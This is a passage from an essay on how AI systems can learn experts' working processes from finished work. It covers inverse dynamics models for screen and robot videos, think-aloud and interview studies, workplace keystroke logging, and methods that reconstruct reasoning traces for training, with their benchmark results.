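Inverse dynamics models can now label videos of humans for robots too, even though their bodies differ. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) first convert a video of human hands into a video of a robot doing the same thing. An inverse dynamics model trained on real robot recordings then infers the joint movements. They tested two robots on seven tasks, such as pouring and brushing, using 50 human videos but no robot demonstrations of each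 task. Adding the converted videos to robot demonstrations of other tasks raised the average success rate from 2.1% to 60.0%. Two earlier methods of using the human videos reached less than 10%. The videos don't show how firmly a hand grips an object, so the method would presumably do worse on tasks that require the right force.

Computer use is an easier case because the viewer and the presenter have the same keyboard and mouse. The inverse dynamics model in *Watch and Learn* (2025) takes two consecutive screens and predicts which of six actions, including clicking, typing and scrolling, came between them. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. A small model trained on these steps and then on human demonstrations chose the right next step 69.3% of the time on AgentNetBench, a test using recorded desktop tasks, compared with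 64.1% without the videos. On OSWorld-Verified, where the agent has to complete whole tasks, success rose from 9.3% to 15.8%. Some of the second gain seems to come from extra computation at test time.

*The First Fully General Computer Action Model* reports a much larger effort, in which the startup Standard Intelligence trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractor recordings and used it to label 11 million hours of screen video. In early tests, an agent trained on the inferred labels did better at mouse tasks than one trained on the contractors' data, but it improved more slowly at typing. The company attributes the slower improvement to errors in the inferred labels.

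Copying text, for example, is hard to infer because it usually changes nothing on the screen. The model can't identify it until the text is pasted, perhaps minutes later. If the user never pastes it, the video may contain no evidence of the copying. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* is an open model that recovers only the inputs "visually implied by the frames".

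Tutorials also give away where to click. The cursor is already on the button at the moment of a click, so a learner trained on that frame can follow the cursor instead of reading the interface, as in the brake light problem. In *T2T Technical Report*, Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026) therefore search backward for an earlier frame in which the button is visible but the cursor is elsewhere. They also discard videos with boxes or arrows drawn around the things to click. They find the actions by looking for small local changes on the screen, because scrolling changes so many pixels that it would otherwise hide them.

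The 16,974 videos yielded 937,912 steps. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on some of this material raised its accuracy at locating items in professional software from 50.3% to 57.9%. On Android tasks with an instruction for each step, the success rate per step rose from 72.6% to 80.4%, and on scrolling steps it rose from 19.1% to 64.6%. But when the requested item wasn't on the screen, the fine-tuned model detected this in none of 54 attempts, while the original model detected it in three. Xie and colleagues had collected examples of missing items but left them out of the training mix, so the model was trained only on requests it could fulfill.

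Even a perfectly inferred action doesn't show why the person took it. Someone who clicks on a spreadsheet cell may want to edit it or to check the formula behind it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels leave out these reasons, and they have a language model write a short rationale for each step using the presenter's speech and the screens before and after the step. Logging clicks and keystrokes removes the need to infer actions, but Liao (2026) notes in *Work2Skill* that even these demonstrations need interpretation in context. Tutorial presenters have also usually rehearsed the steps, so their videos show little of how someone would work them out.

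### Two investigations that end in the same patch

Yang and colleagues' formula for an inverse dynamics model shows what happens when several actions could explain a change:

$$p(a \mid s, s') = \frac{T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b T(s' \mid s, b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

Here *T* is the probability that an action turns *s* into *s*′, and π is the policy of whoever is acting. If two actions are equally likely to produce the change, *T* doesn't help to identify which one was taken. The inference then depends on how often the actor takes each action in *s*, which is what the learner is trying to find out. Yang and colleagues raise the same objection to Behavioral Cloning from Observation, whose inverse dynamics model is first trained on data from a random policy.

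The problem is minor when the choice is between saving a file from the menu or with a keyboard shortcut, but much more serious for finished work, where only the last state survives and a single change may represent an afternoon's effort.

Two developers could submit the same one-line patch for the invoice bug after different amounts of checking. One searches and asks a colleague, learns that nobody needs the old rounding, and then corrects the library function. The other corrects it without checking whether anyone needs the old rounding.

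A video would show the difference between the two developers within a minute, but the company's repository wouldn't, because the code before and after the patch is the same for both. Searching and asking changed what the first developer knew but didn't change any files, so an inverse dynamics model that compares the two versions of the code would infer only one action, the edit.

Suppose somebody tells the model that there are two possible investigations, and it treats each as one long action. Half of all developers ask first, and the other half always change the library. As before, no other team needs the old rounding in 70% of jobs. The probability that a library fix came from someone who asked is then

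$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.41$$

A model that picks the more probable explanation, as Behavioral Cloning from Observation does, will label every library fix as made without asking. It will infer that the developer asked only when the patch is a local fix, which is 15% of jobs, although developers asked in 50%. A learner trained on these labels will ask too rarely. It will also have no examples of a developer asking and then safely changing the library, because in every job labeled as asking, another team needs the old rounding.

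Sampling explanations in proportion to their probabilities would restore the right frequencies, but only because this example supplies the share of developers who ask, a number the patches don't contain. Saved intermediate versions would help a little by showing edits that a developer tried and then reversed, but they wouldn't show the developer's question.

Practice doesn't recover the question the expert asked either. Torabi and colleagues' survey describes a method in which the agent takes as many actions as it needs to get close to the next frame of a demonstration. When the frames are close together, there are few ways to get from one to the next. But an agent rewarded only for reproducing the finished patch can go straight to the library and make the edit without asking that question.

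## Recording experts' reasoning as they work

Nobody can recover the developer's question from her patch, but her company could have recorded it when she asked. It could keep her drafts, log her keystrokes, save her notes and messages, have her talk while she works, or interview her. These records fill different gaps in the finished work:

| Record | Hidden context | Her actions | Her reasons | Situations she never entered |
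|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and saved versions | Rarely | Edits only | Only if someone comments on them | No |
| Clicks, keystrokes and screenshots | If it appears on the screen | Nearly all, on that computer | No | No |
| Notes and messages | If someone writes it down | Questions to colleagues | As she explains them to others | No |
| Thinking aloud | What she has in mind at the time | Some | Those she is aware of | No |
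| Structured interviews | Some of what she takes for granted | In outline | Many, but some are guesses | If the interviewer asks "what if" |

### Drafts, keystrokes and notes

Drafts are easy to collect because most programmers and writers already save them. When Handshake offered to buy Jules Roscoe's reporting files, it asked for at least fifty documents per story. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Handshake called the progression from draft to published article to correction "the single most useful thing a newsroom holds for us". An editor's markup shows two versions of a passage and which one a professional preferred. A correction shows how a reporter dealt with a mistake, which finished work usually doesn't show. But drafts don't record the events that prompted a change, such as a phone call that led a reporter to rewrite her opening.

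Keystroke logs can also capture the searches and questions that come between drafts. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) relays an April Reuters report that Meta would record its US employees' mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a list of work apps and websites. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, was meant to help models with basic computer use, such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Clicks may be enough to teach these skills, because the screen shows most of what determines which menu item to choose.

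Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes a memo in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, imagined agents that "primarily do the work" while employees "direct, review and help them improve". Such agents would need the employees' judgment, but even a complete log of what employees saw and typed leaves out their reasons.

Employees couldn't opt out on their work laptops, though Meta didn't run the program in Europe, where privacy and labor laws prevent such tracking. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reported in early June that more than 1,500 workers had signed a petition and that Meta now let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption. On June 22, Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported that Meta was halting the program because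 it had exposed sensitive data to the whole company. That data included private conversations, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The program was still on hold in mid-September, and Meta hadn't said whether it had ever trained a model on the data.

The program therefore offers no evidence about how much a model can learn from keystrokes, but its pause button illustrates a lasting difficulty. People will pause the recording during their most sensitive work, so the recordings will still lack some of the hidden context.

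Notes and messages can supply facts that never appear in drafts, such as what a source told a reporter by phone. But people often write notes only for themselves. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) cites research showing that descriptions people make for their own later use are compact and full of private references. It also cites a creativity test in which people censored their ideas more when writing them down than when saying them aloud.

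### Thinking aloud

Speech may therefore capture more than notes do. In a think-aloud study, a person says whatever she is thinking as she works on a task. In Ericsson and Simon's model, the information she is attending to is already in short-term memory, so she can voice it without recalling or inferring anything extra, and talking should barely change how she thinks. If a researcher asks for reasons she wasn't thinking about, she has to infer them, so her answer is a guess.

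The same thing happens when the question comes too late. After many similar tasks, people remember little about any one of them, so they piece together a general account. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who could correctly anticipate which patterns meant a win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the patterns differed, he said he didn't know, but when they pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the signals.

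Accounts given at the time can be much more reliable. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated the rule they were following on each trial, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also found that talking during a decision generally revealed more of the steps than talking afterwards. However, in other experiments covering four tasks, thinking aloud changed people's accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between gambles, and it generally slowed them down. Retrospective accounts showed substantial forgetting or invention in all four tasks.

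The larger problem is that people leave out some of their reasoning. Ericsson and Simon found that people report a step less often and less fully once practice has made it automatic. In one experiment, people had memorized pairs of words by using linking words, and ten extra rounds of practice made them less likely to mention the links. People also tend to stop talking when they are under heavy mental load. An expert is therefore likely to say the least about the decisions she has practiced most and the ones she finds hardest.

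Omissions in an expert's transcript are harmful in training data because behavior cloning reproduces them. If the developer checks for dependent teams so automatically that she never mentions it, a model trained on her transcripts will learn to write reasoning that omits the check. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that such a transcript is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

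### Invented reasons

An expert who is asked afterwards why she did something may answer with a plausible theory instead of a memory. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected evidence that people often do this. In one study, 52 passersby compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, chose the best and explained their choice. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

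Another experiment tested a judgment closer to the kind professionals make. Participants read an application for a job as a crisis counselor, in which the researchers had varied details such as whether the applicant spilled coffee during her interview. The participants then rated the applicant and estimated how much each detail had influenced their ratings. For ratings of her intelligence, their estimates correlated 0.94 with the true effects. For ratings of how likable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14. Other people, who had only a summary of the details, guessed the effects on each rating about as accurately as the participants did.

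If experts are no better at this, a developer asked to explain her patch a month later may give reasons that a language model could have written from the patch alone.

Critics have disputed this conclusion, and a reanalysis of the counselor experiment found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own mental processes. Ericsson and Simon argue that reports are inaccurate when researchers ask for information that people never paid attention to, because people then have to infer the answer. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can be accurate when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and that research on complex judgments, mostly those made by clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, has sometimes found such accuracy.

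Both positions imply that the developer can report that the payments team relies on truncated figures, because she learned this consciously and it is an obvious reason to leave the library alone. If something about a bug report made her suspicious before she asked anyone, her explanation of that suspicion deserves less trust.

### What experts leave out when they explain

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for identifying the steps experts omit. In a typical version, an interviewer asks several experts what they decide at each point in a task and what would make them choose differently. The interviewer then merges the answers into one procedure for the experts to correct.

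Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, used these interviews to measure how much surgeons leave out. They filmed three surgeons with reputations as outstanding teachers while each demonstrated a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to a trainee. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and to be as thorough as possible. They then interviewed the surgeons and compared what each had said on film with a list of steps and decisions drawn from the interviews:

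| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

If the surgeons omitted decisions independently of one another, a learner who heard all three would still miss about a quarter of the decisions, because 0.57 × 0.75 × 0.62 ≈ 0.27. The true share missed is probably higher, since the same practiced decisions are likely to become automatic for all three surgeons.

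The list came from the same three surgeons, so it can't include a decision that all of them forgot even in the interviews. But some decisions, such as which instrument to use to remove a growth, may not have arisen with the patient they were treating. The surgeons were also explaining the procedure to a beginner, which is a different task from voicing their own thoughts.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar test, but its list of steps was more independent because the researchers also interviewed three other surgeons to make it. Three experts taught an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. On average, they left out 73% of the decisions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 51% of the actions. The 73% is rough because the list had only five decisions. When a trained interviewer questioned them, the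 experts described an average of 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting.

These interviews also take a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise. At that rate, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need at least 15 years to document a thousand one-hour bug fixes, so a company would have to interview its developers about kinds of bugs instead. Those interviews might produce a general instruction to ask who depends on a library function before changing it, a step that a developer who remembers the answer never demonstrates.

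Human trainees seem to benefit from such instructions. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to learn the airway procedure from either a traditional course or one based on interviews with six surgeons. Those who took the interview-based course averaged 17.75 out of 19 when performing the procedure on a dummy, compared with 15.14 for the others. Scores on a written test didn't differ significantly.

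The design favored the interview-based course, because its instructor was one of the surgeons interviewed and the checklist for scoring the trainees came from the same interviews. The equivalent experiment for AI would train one model on records of the process and another on finished work alone. MIT Technology Review found no test of this kind for company archives.

### Knowledge that nobody can state

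The surgeons may have left out some things because they couldn't put them into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell", a phrase Nisbett and Wilson quote. He meant that people can do something skillfully without being able to describe how. For example, one decision on Sullivan and colleagues' list is how hard to push the camera without causing harm. A surgeon might judge this well every time and still be unable to explain it to a trainee.

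One reply is that a learner can infer the rule from enough of the expert's behavior, without an explanation. Behavior cloning doesn't require the expert to state anything. The Minecraft model learned to chop down trees from recordings of people who didn't explain how they did it.

This reply works when the learner can see what the expert is responding to. More examples then help the learner identify the expert's unstated rule, provided they are varied enough to rule out shortcuts. The reply fails for the surgeon's push because a film doesn't record the resistance she feels. A force sensor would supply more of that hidden context than another interview would.

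By contrast, the developer could easily say from memory which teams depend on the library, but nobody could infer this from her patches. Imitation may therefore work better for skills that experts can't describe than for facts they haven't written down.

### Recording corrections instead

An expert who can't describe her own method may still notice what is wrong with someone else's answer. In a September 2026 engineering post, Meta describes an AI agent for compliance assessments that collects experts' corrections. The agent works from more than 200 text files of the organization's positions and definitions, and from separate step-by-step procedures called recipes.

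When an expert corrects the agent, the system checks whether the agent could have reached the right conclusion from the material it had. If it could, the recipe is at fault, and if not, the files are missing some knowledge. If the experts themselves disagree, the system refers the question to them. An earlier version tried to identify the cause from how the expert phrased the correction, but that was unreliable. The system then drafts a change to the files, without retraining the underlying model, reruns the original case and a set of older ones, and sends the change to an expert for approval.

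This check distinguishes hidden context from faulty reasoning, which finished assessments alone can't do. The corrections also respond to the agent's own mistakes, so they cover situations the expert might never have got into herself. Meta reports that, after six weeks of development, experts rated the agent's output useful almost all the time and assessments took minutes instead of days. However, Meta compares the agent's output only with that of early versions and gives no accuracy figures.

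## Reconstructing the process behind finished work

Companies can start recording how people do their work, but they have no such record for most of the patches, memos and analyses they already own. Some AI developers therefore have a language model write a process that could have led to the finished work, then train on that process together with the result.

This is a form of inference. If *x* is the task, *y* the finished work and *z* a possible process between them, Bayes' rule gives

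$$p(z \mid x, y) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here *p*(*z* | *x*) is the probability that someone given the task would proceed this way, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that this process would produce this piece of work. An inverse dynamics model infers a single action between two recorded states in the same way, but *z* may stand for a whole afternoon of work.

Suppose the developer fixed the invoice bug by correcting the library, after asking a colleague whether other teams relied on the old rounding. Someone who saw only the patch might plausibly infer that she read the function, noticed the truncation and fixed it. A process is useful for training if a learner that imitates it does better on new tasks, even if nobody ever followed that process. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a method for writing new reasoning to accompany a stronger model's answers. Its stated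 goal is to produce a useful trace, not to recover the stronger model's hidden reasoning. The paper also cites earlier work in which synthetic reasoning sometimes made better training data than the original reasoning.

### The thinking behind a text

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text as the compressed result of its author's thinking. They split mathematical web pages into chunks of about eight sentences and had GPT-4o-mini write the missing background knowledge and reasoning behind each chunk. They then trained a small model, TinyLlama 1.1B, on the original text together with these generated thoughts.

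Every version of the model trained on 8 billion tokens. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the version trained repeatedly on the same 480 million tokens of original text scored 5.7%, the one trained only on fresh text scored 11.2%, and the one trained with inferred thoughts scored 25.4%. A version trained on GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of the pages, with reasoning steps added, scored 19.4%. The fairest comparison is between these last two, because both relied on the same stronger model, and the version with inferred thoughts scored six points higher.

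Ruan and colleagues also had a model write its own thoughts, in a procedure called BoLT. For each chunk of text *X*, the model samples four candidate thoughts *Z* and picks one with a probability proportional to

$$w = \frac{p(Z)\; p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

The numerator again follows Bayes' rule, favoring thoughts that are likely in themselves and that predict the text well. The denominator is the probability that the model writes this thought after reading the text, so thoughts that the model produces too easily in hindsight get less weight. The model then trains on the chosen thoughts and writes better ones in the next round. Its MATH score rose over three rounds. GPT-4o-mini supplied thoughts only for a smaller starting corpus, so the later gains can't all come from copying a stronger model.

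Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, apply a similar idea to stories and essays, where no test can check the answer. Their method, REER, searches for the reasoning that makes a good existing text most predictable:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, z)$$

A language model drafts a plan and then rewrites it one segment at a time while looking at the finished text. The search keeps a rewrite only if it lowers the finished text's perplexity (PPL), which falls as a model gives the text a higher probability. The prompt forbids copying from the finished text, because a plan that quoted the whole story would easily lower the perplexity.

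Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on 20,000 of these trajectories, mixed with public reasoning data. It scored 87.5 on a test of creative continuation graded by GPT-4o. A version trained on the first drafts of the plans scored 84.5, and one trained only on the public data scored 73.7. The three-point difference is evidence that the search helps. The 13.8-point difference is harder to interpret because the public-data version also lacked the stories that came with the trajectories, so some of the gain may come from training on good stories.

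The writing model was also prompted to include phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait". This hesitation was invented, since the model already had the finished story. Still, without these phrases, the trained model's score on literature and arts tasks fell from 70.6 to 62.0.

REER's criterion leaves out *p*(*z* | *x*), the probability that anyone would come up with the reasoning before seeing the result. This omission may not matter much for a story, since any plan that leads to a good story will do, but it matters a great deal for the invoice bug. If the reasoning before a library fix is "I should ask whether anyone relies on the old rounding", the fix has a probability of only 70%. If the reasoning is "Nobody relies on the old rounding", the probability is close to 100%. A search for low perplexity would keep the second sentence, which is the unchecked diagnosis that a self-deluded agent writes.

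### Simulated histories of real code

Reconstructed processes can include actions as well as thoughts. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model simulate how someone might have built each of about 300,000 code repositories. In the simulation, a main agent writes the requirements and decides what order to create the files in. Other agents then plan each file, read the files it depends on and write it. To keep the model from inventing code, the researchers gave it the repository's real file structure and replaced whatever it "read" or "wrote" with the real contents. They also tried improving the reasoning with REER's search.

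They continued the training of Llama-3-8B on mixtures that differed only in the form of this code, with the same number of tokens in each:

| Test | Raw code | Simulated history | History with searched reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 34.76 | 36.59 | 37.20 |
| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.16 | 34.51 | 36.46 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.94 | 61.94 | 60.96 |
| APTBench (skills for coding and research agents) | 29.02 | 30.10 | 29.65 |

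The gains are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the best result there is four more problems solved. The search made the code more predictable but slightly lowered the average on agent skills. The gains may be small partly because the histories are so tidy. The simulated developers can only read and write files, and each file appears in its final form, so the histories contain no failed tests or discarded edits.

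*daVinci-Dev* (2026) starts from pull requests, which are proposed code changes with their descriptions and often several successive commits (saved sets of edits). It rearranges about ten million of them to resemble an agent's work: the issue comes first, then the relevant files, then the edits in their original order, with short explanations written by a language model. The order of the commits is real evidence about the process, but the paper reconstructs the search for relevant files from the list of files in the final change. The learner therefore never sees a programmer look in the wrong place, or read a file and leave it unchanged.

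The developers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on this material before fine-tuning it on agents' attempts at software tasks. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With a small public fine-tuning set, the rebuilt pull requests raised the share of solved issues from 38.0% to 46.4%. With a larger set of successful attempts, they raised it only from 56.6% to 58.2%. Good records of real attempts seem to provide much of the same training as the rebuilt pull requests. The comparison model skipped this stage of training, so the gain combines the effects of the format and of billions of extra tokens of code. An earlier recipe that taught finding files and editing them as separate tasks reached about 46% with the same small fine-tuning set, but used more than twice as many tokens.

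### From patches to trajectories

A method published in May 2026 has an agent redo the search behind a finished patch, using the patch only as a guide. Developers of coding agents usually have a strong model, the teacher, attempt real issues, and then fine-tune a student model on the attempts that pass the tests. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that passing the tests doesn't distinguish a careful investigation from a lucky edit after a hundred aimless steps. One teacher also failed on 70.2% of the training issues, so those issues supplied no examples, even though each came with a developer's patch.

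The method, P2T, first works backward from the patch. A proposer model lists the facts and milestones someone would need before the fix made sense. Each item, or node, comes with an action that would establish it, such as opening a file or running a script. A critic model deletes nodes whose action would occur only to someone who had seen the patch. The remaining nodes form a graph, with arrows from each node to those that depend on it. The median graph has 18 nodes, and about two thirds of all nodes are facts a solver can find by reading the code.

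In the next phase, which works forward, a solver that can't see the patch proposes two continuations of ten steps each, running real commands in a copy of the repository. In each continuation, a curator model may rewrite one step to steer the solver toward a node whose prerequisites it has already established. The solver then redoes the remaining steps itself.

P2T scores every step. Let *U*ₜ be the set of nodes established by step *t*. A node counts as established only if the solver has taken a suitable action and the output supports the statement. Let *A*ₜ₋₁ be the nodes available before the step, meaning those not yet established whose prerequisites all are. Then

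$$\mathrm{Prog}_t = \frac{|U_t \setminus U_{t-1}|}{\max(|A_{t-1}|,\,1)} \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,U_t \setminus U_{t-1} \subseteq A_{t-1}\,\big]$$

The fraction is the number of newly established nodes divided by the number available. The last factor is 1 if all the new nodes were available and 0 otherwise, so a step that proposes a fix plan before finding the facts behind it scores 0.

A segment's score is the sum of its steps' scores, but it drops to zero if the curator's rewritten step fails an evidence check. The step passes only if every file or function it mentions has appeared earlier and a judge model classifies its claims as following from the information already available to the solver. P2T keeps the shortest segment that reaches a minimum score, adds the first half to the trajectory, and repeats the procedure from there. If the final patch fails the tests, P2T discards the trajectory.

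One of the training issues concerns moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their code. A function that lists security rules ignored the user's filter and returned the rules for every group. The developer changed one line, replacing a direct lookup of the word "Filter" with a helper function that neighboring functions already used. When the proposer listed "the fix is to call the helper" as a fact, the critic rejected it as a leak from the patch. The replacement had to give the location of the bug, the pattern used elsewhere in the code, and a plan combining the two. The final graph had ten facts and six milestones.

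After the solver had reproduced the bug and found the suspicious line, four facts were available. Without the curator, it turned to the backend code and established one of them, for a score of 0.25. The curator replaced an empty step with a search for how the neighboring function handles filters, which also established one of the four. The solver then opened the helper's definition, establishing one of five available facts, and checked whether other files used it, establishing one of four. The segment scored 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.70, above the minimum of about 0.5. P2T kept it over another segment that had the same score but was longer. In the original attempt, which had no curator, the solver spent another hundred steps rewriting the backend and broke an existing test.

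The evidence check would have rejected a rewritten step that included the claim that the direct lookup fails because it needs an exact match. The claim is true and is in the graph, but the solver hadn't yet read the lookup function.

With about 1,800 training issues, P2T produced these results for a 32-billion-parameter student on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training data | Issues solved | Cost per issue |
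|---|---|---|
| Teacher's passing attempts | 39.6% | $0.92 |
| Passing attempts from four rounds of tries | 43.2% | $0.86 |
| P2T, cut to the size of the first set | 42.4% | $0.85 |
| P2T, all trajectories | 50.4% | $0.78 |

The full gain is 10.8 percentage points, with a cost reduction of about 15%. With the same number of trajectories, the gain is only 2.8 points, or 0.8 points (four issues out of 500) with a different teacher. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having more examples, especially of problems the teacher couldn't solve unaided. Extra computing power alone doesn't explain the benefit, because four rounds of ordinary attempts used about 20% more computing power than P2T and still did much worse. P2T may help mainly by turning patches into worked examples of hard problems.

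The method needs a test suite to confirm the final result, which most office work doesn't have. It also shows the student fewer mistakes than a solver would normally make. The shorter trajectories mean the student takes less compute to run, but they may give it less practice in noticing when its approach is wrong.

### Hindsight leakage

In the P2T experiments, without the evidence check, the curator's rewritten steps could mention files nobody had opened and conclusions nobody had reached, and the student's success rate fell from 50.4% to 43.2%. This is called hindsight leakage. Someone who writes out a process already knowing the answer tends to omit the search and doubt that came before it. A student that imitates this account learns to skip the same steps without knowing the answer.

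*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the effect on mathematics with matched pairs of solutions, one written with the answer visible and one without. The first kind were shorter and stated the answer earlier, but student models trained on them wrote longer solutions than the other students and got more of them wrong. On problems that both students answered, the student trained on answer-visible solutions scored 9.5 points lower with Qwen3-8B and 21.1 points lower with the smaller Qwen3-4B. It also failed to finish more often. With Qwen3-8B, it left 7.4% of problems unfinished, compared with 0.4% for the other student. Perhaps a student trained only on direct routes to the answer doesn't learn how to search when it can't find one.

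In medicine, a student model can learn to reason from a diagnosis that nobody gave it. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) had an eight-billion-parameter teacher explain cases while seeing the correct diagnosis, then trained a much smaller student on the explanations. The student's diagnoses showed signs of a leaked label in 33.9% of cases, and accuracy was 18 percentage points lower when that label was wrong. After the researchers filtered the training explanations, these signs appeared in only 3 of 2,000 cases, and overall accuracy improved slightly. The unfiltered student resembles the self-driving car that took its own speed as evidence of a dry road, because it relied on information that only its teacher had.

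A filter can catch an explanation that mentions a supplied answer, but it is less likely to catch one that appears not to rely on the answer, even though the right file is opened on the first try every time. *Context-CoT* (2026) therefore has the teacher solve the task without the answer first, and uses the grading criteria only to make specific corrections when needed. P2T's blind solver serves the same purpose.

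*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) defends working backward because it's usually easier to find the idea behind a known solution than to discover it from the problem. That seems right, and it's also why leakage is hard to avoid. The paper concedes that it isn't clear in advance whether ideas found in hindsight are suitable to predict in foresight. For problems with checkable answers, it proposes generating several ideas and testing whether a model can solve the problem with each. This would remove useless ideas, but an idea can be very helpful once supplied and still be nearly impossible to think of from the problem alone.

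### Advice the student won't have

The information that shapes a trajectory needn't be the answer. An agent that has failed at a task five times could get a summary of those attempts and do better on the sixth, but a student trained on the sixth attempt won't have that summary when it meets a new task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Trail*, tested whether this matters. They collected five attempts at each of 300 software issues in several ways, trained a 124-billion-parameter model on each set three times, and averaged the results on two benchmarks of new issues:

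| How the agent produced its attempts | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63.33% | 41.22% |
| With a summary of earlier attempts in view | 62.00% | 38.44% |
| With a reviewer's advice, kept in the training data | 64.56% | 41.63% |
| With the same advice, removed before training | 63.00% | 42.23% |
| With SWE-Trail but no earlier attempts | 63.44% | 41.95% |
| With SWE-Trail and earlier attempts | 65.67% | 42.82% |

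Students trained on attempts made with the summary in view did worse than those trained on independent attempts. Li and colleagues suggest that the students had learned to rely on advice that was missing at test time. This explanation doesn't fully fit their second experiment, in which students trained with a reviewer's advice left in the data did slightly better than the baseline on both benchmarks. Removing the advice helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other. It also left the agent's actions unchanged, so the data no longer included the information that had prompted some of them.

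The paper's own method, SWE-Trail, uses the earlier attempts without showing them to the agent. In all five earlier attempts at one issue in a Rust library, the agent had made a one-line edit and then gone back to reading code without testing the edit. SWE-Trail derived a rule from this for recognizing the same situation in a new attempt. When that situation arose, the agent proposed several next actions based on what it could normally see. SWE-Trail briefly tried two of them, reading more files and running the tests, and continued with the tests because they produced better evidence. Four of the five new attempts solved the issue. In each of them, the decision to run the tests came from the agent, and its reasons referred only to things a student could also see.

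This raised the average by 2.33 points on one benchmark and 1.60 on the other, compared with independent attempts. All three training runs beat all three baseline runs on both benchmarks, the strongest result possible when comparing three runs with three (*p* = 0.05). How much the earlier attempts themselves contributed is less certain, because the confidence intervals for the difference between the last two rows include zero.

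The same experiment is a reason not to judge training data by how often the attempts succeed. Without earlier attempts, SWE-Trail succeeded in 329 of 1,500 tries, compared with 292 for independent sampling, but the student's score on the multilingual benchmark improved by only 0.11 points.

### Whether any of this recovers the expert's reasons

These experiments count solved problems or rate finished texts, so they measure whether a reconstructed process is useful. To test whether it is also accurate, researchers would have to take work whose process was well recorded, reconstruct the process from the finished work alone, and compare the reconstruction with the record.

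In P2T, giving the blind solver the facts from the graph raised its success rate from 29% to 65%, and a script that reproduces the bug raised it to 84%. The graph therefore contains information that helps to solve the issue, but this doesn't show how the developer solved it. The developer may have already known much of that information, or found the bug by a different route. In the moto example, the curator chose to look at the neighboring function because the graph listed that fact as available. It instead wrote that the function was the closest relative of the faulty one, a sensible reason that the evidence check approved. Under its instructions, the curator's output "must read as if a skilled developer wrote it from scratch".

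Better writing won't solve this. Like an inverse dynamics model, the writing model has to choose between two investigations that end in the same patch, so it falls back on its priors about how developers work. It also has a lot to guess. *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software* (2025) cites interviews and surveys in which developers divided the rationale for a code commit into 15 components.

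P2T would fail on the invoice bug for a more practical reason. Each node in its graph needs an action that the solver can take, and the solver can only view and edit files, run commands and write down thoughts. It can't ask a colleague, and the payments team's code is in another repository. A writing model that had to explain the library fix anyway would probably write that a fault should be fixed at its source. For the local fix, it would write that a small change is safer. Both principles are respectable, but a stranger could have guessed either from the patch.

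A learner trained on these explanations would see two identical bug reports followed by opposite principles. With no way to tell which principle applies, it would have to guess, as it did with the patches, and then argue for its guess. The 0.61 nats of uncertainty from the 70/30 example would remain, but in the first sentence of the reasoning instead of in the patch.

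## DAgger: expert labels on the learner's own states

A recorded or reconstructed process still covers only the route the expert took. The developer's company could help an agent that leaves this route by letting it go wrong and then asking the developer what it should do.

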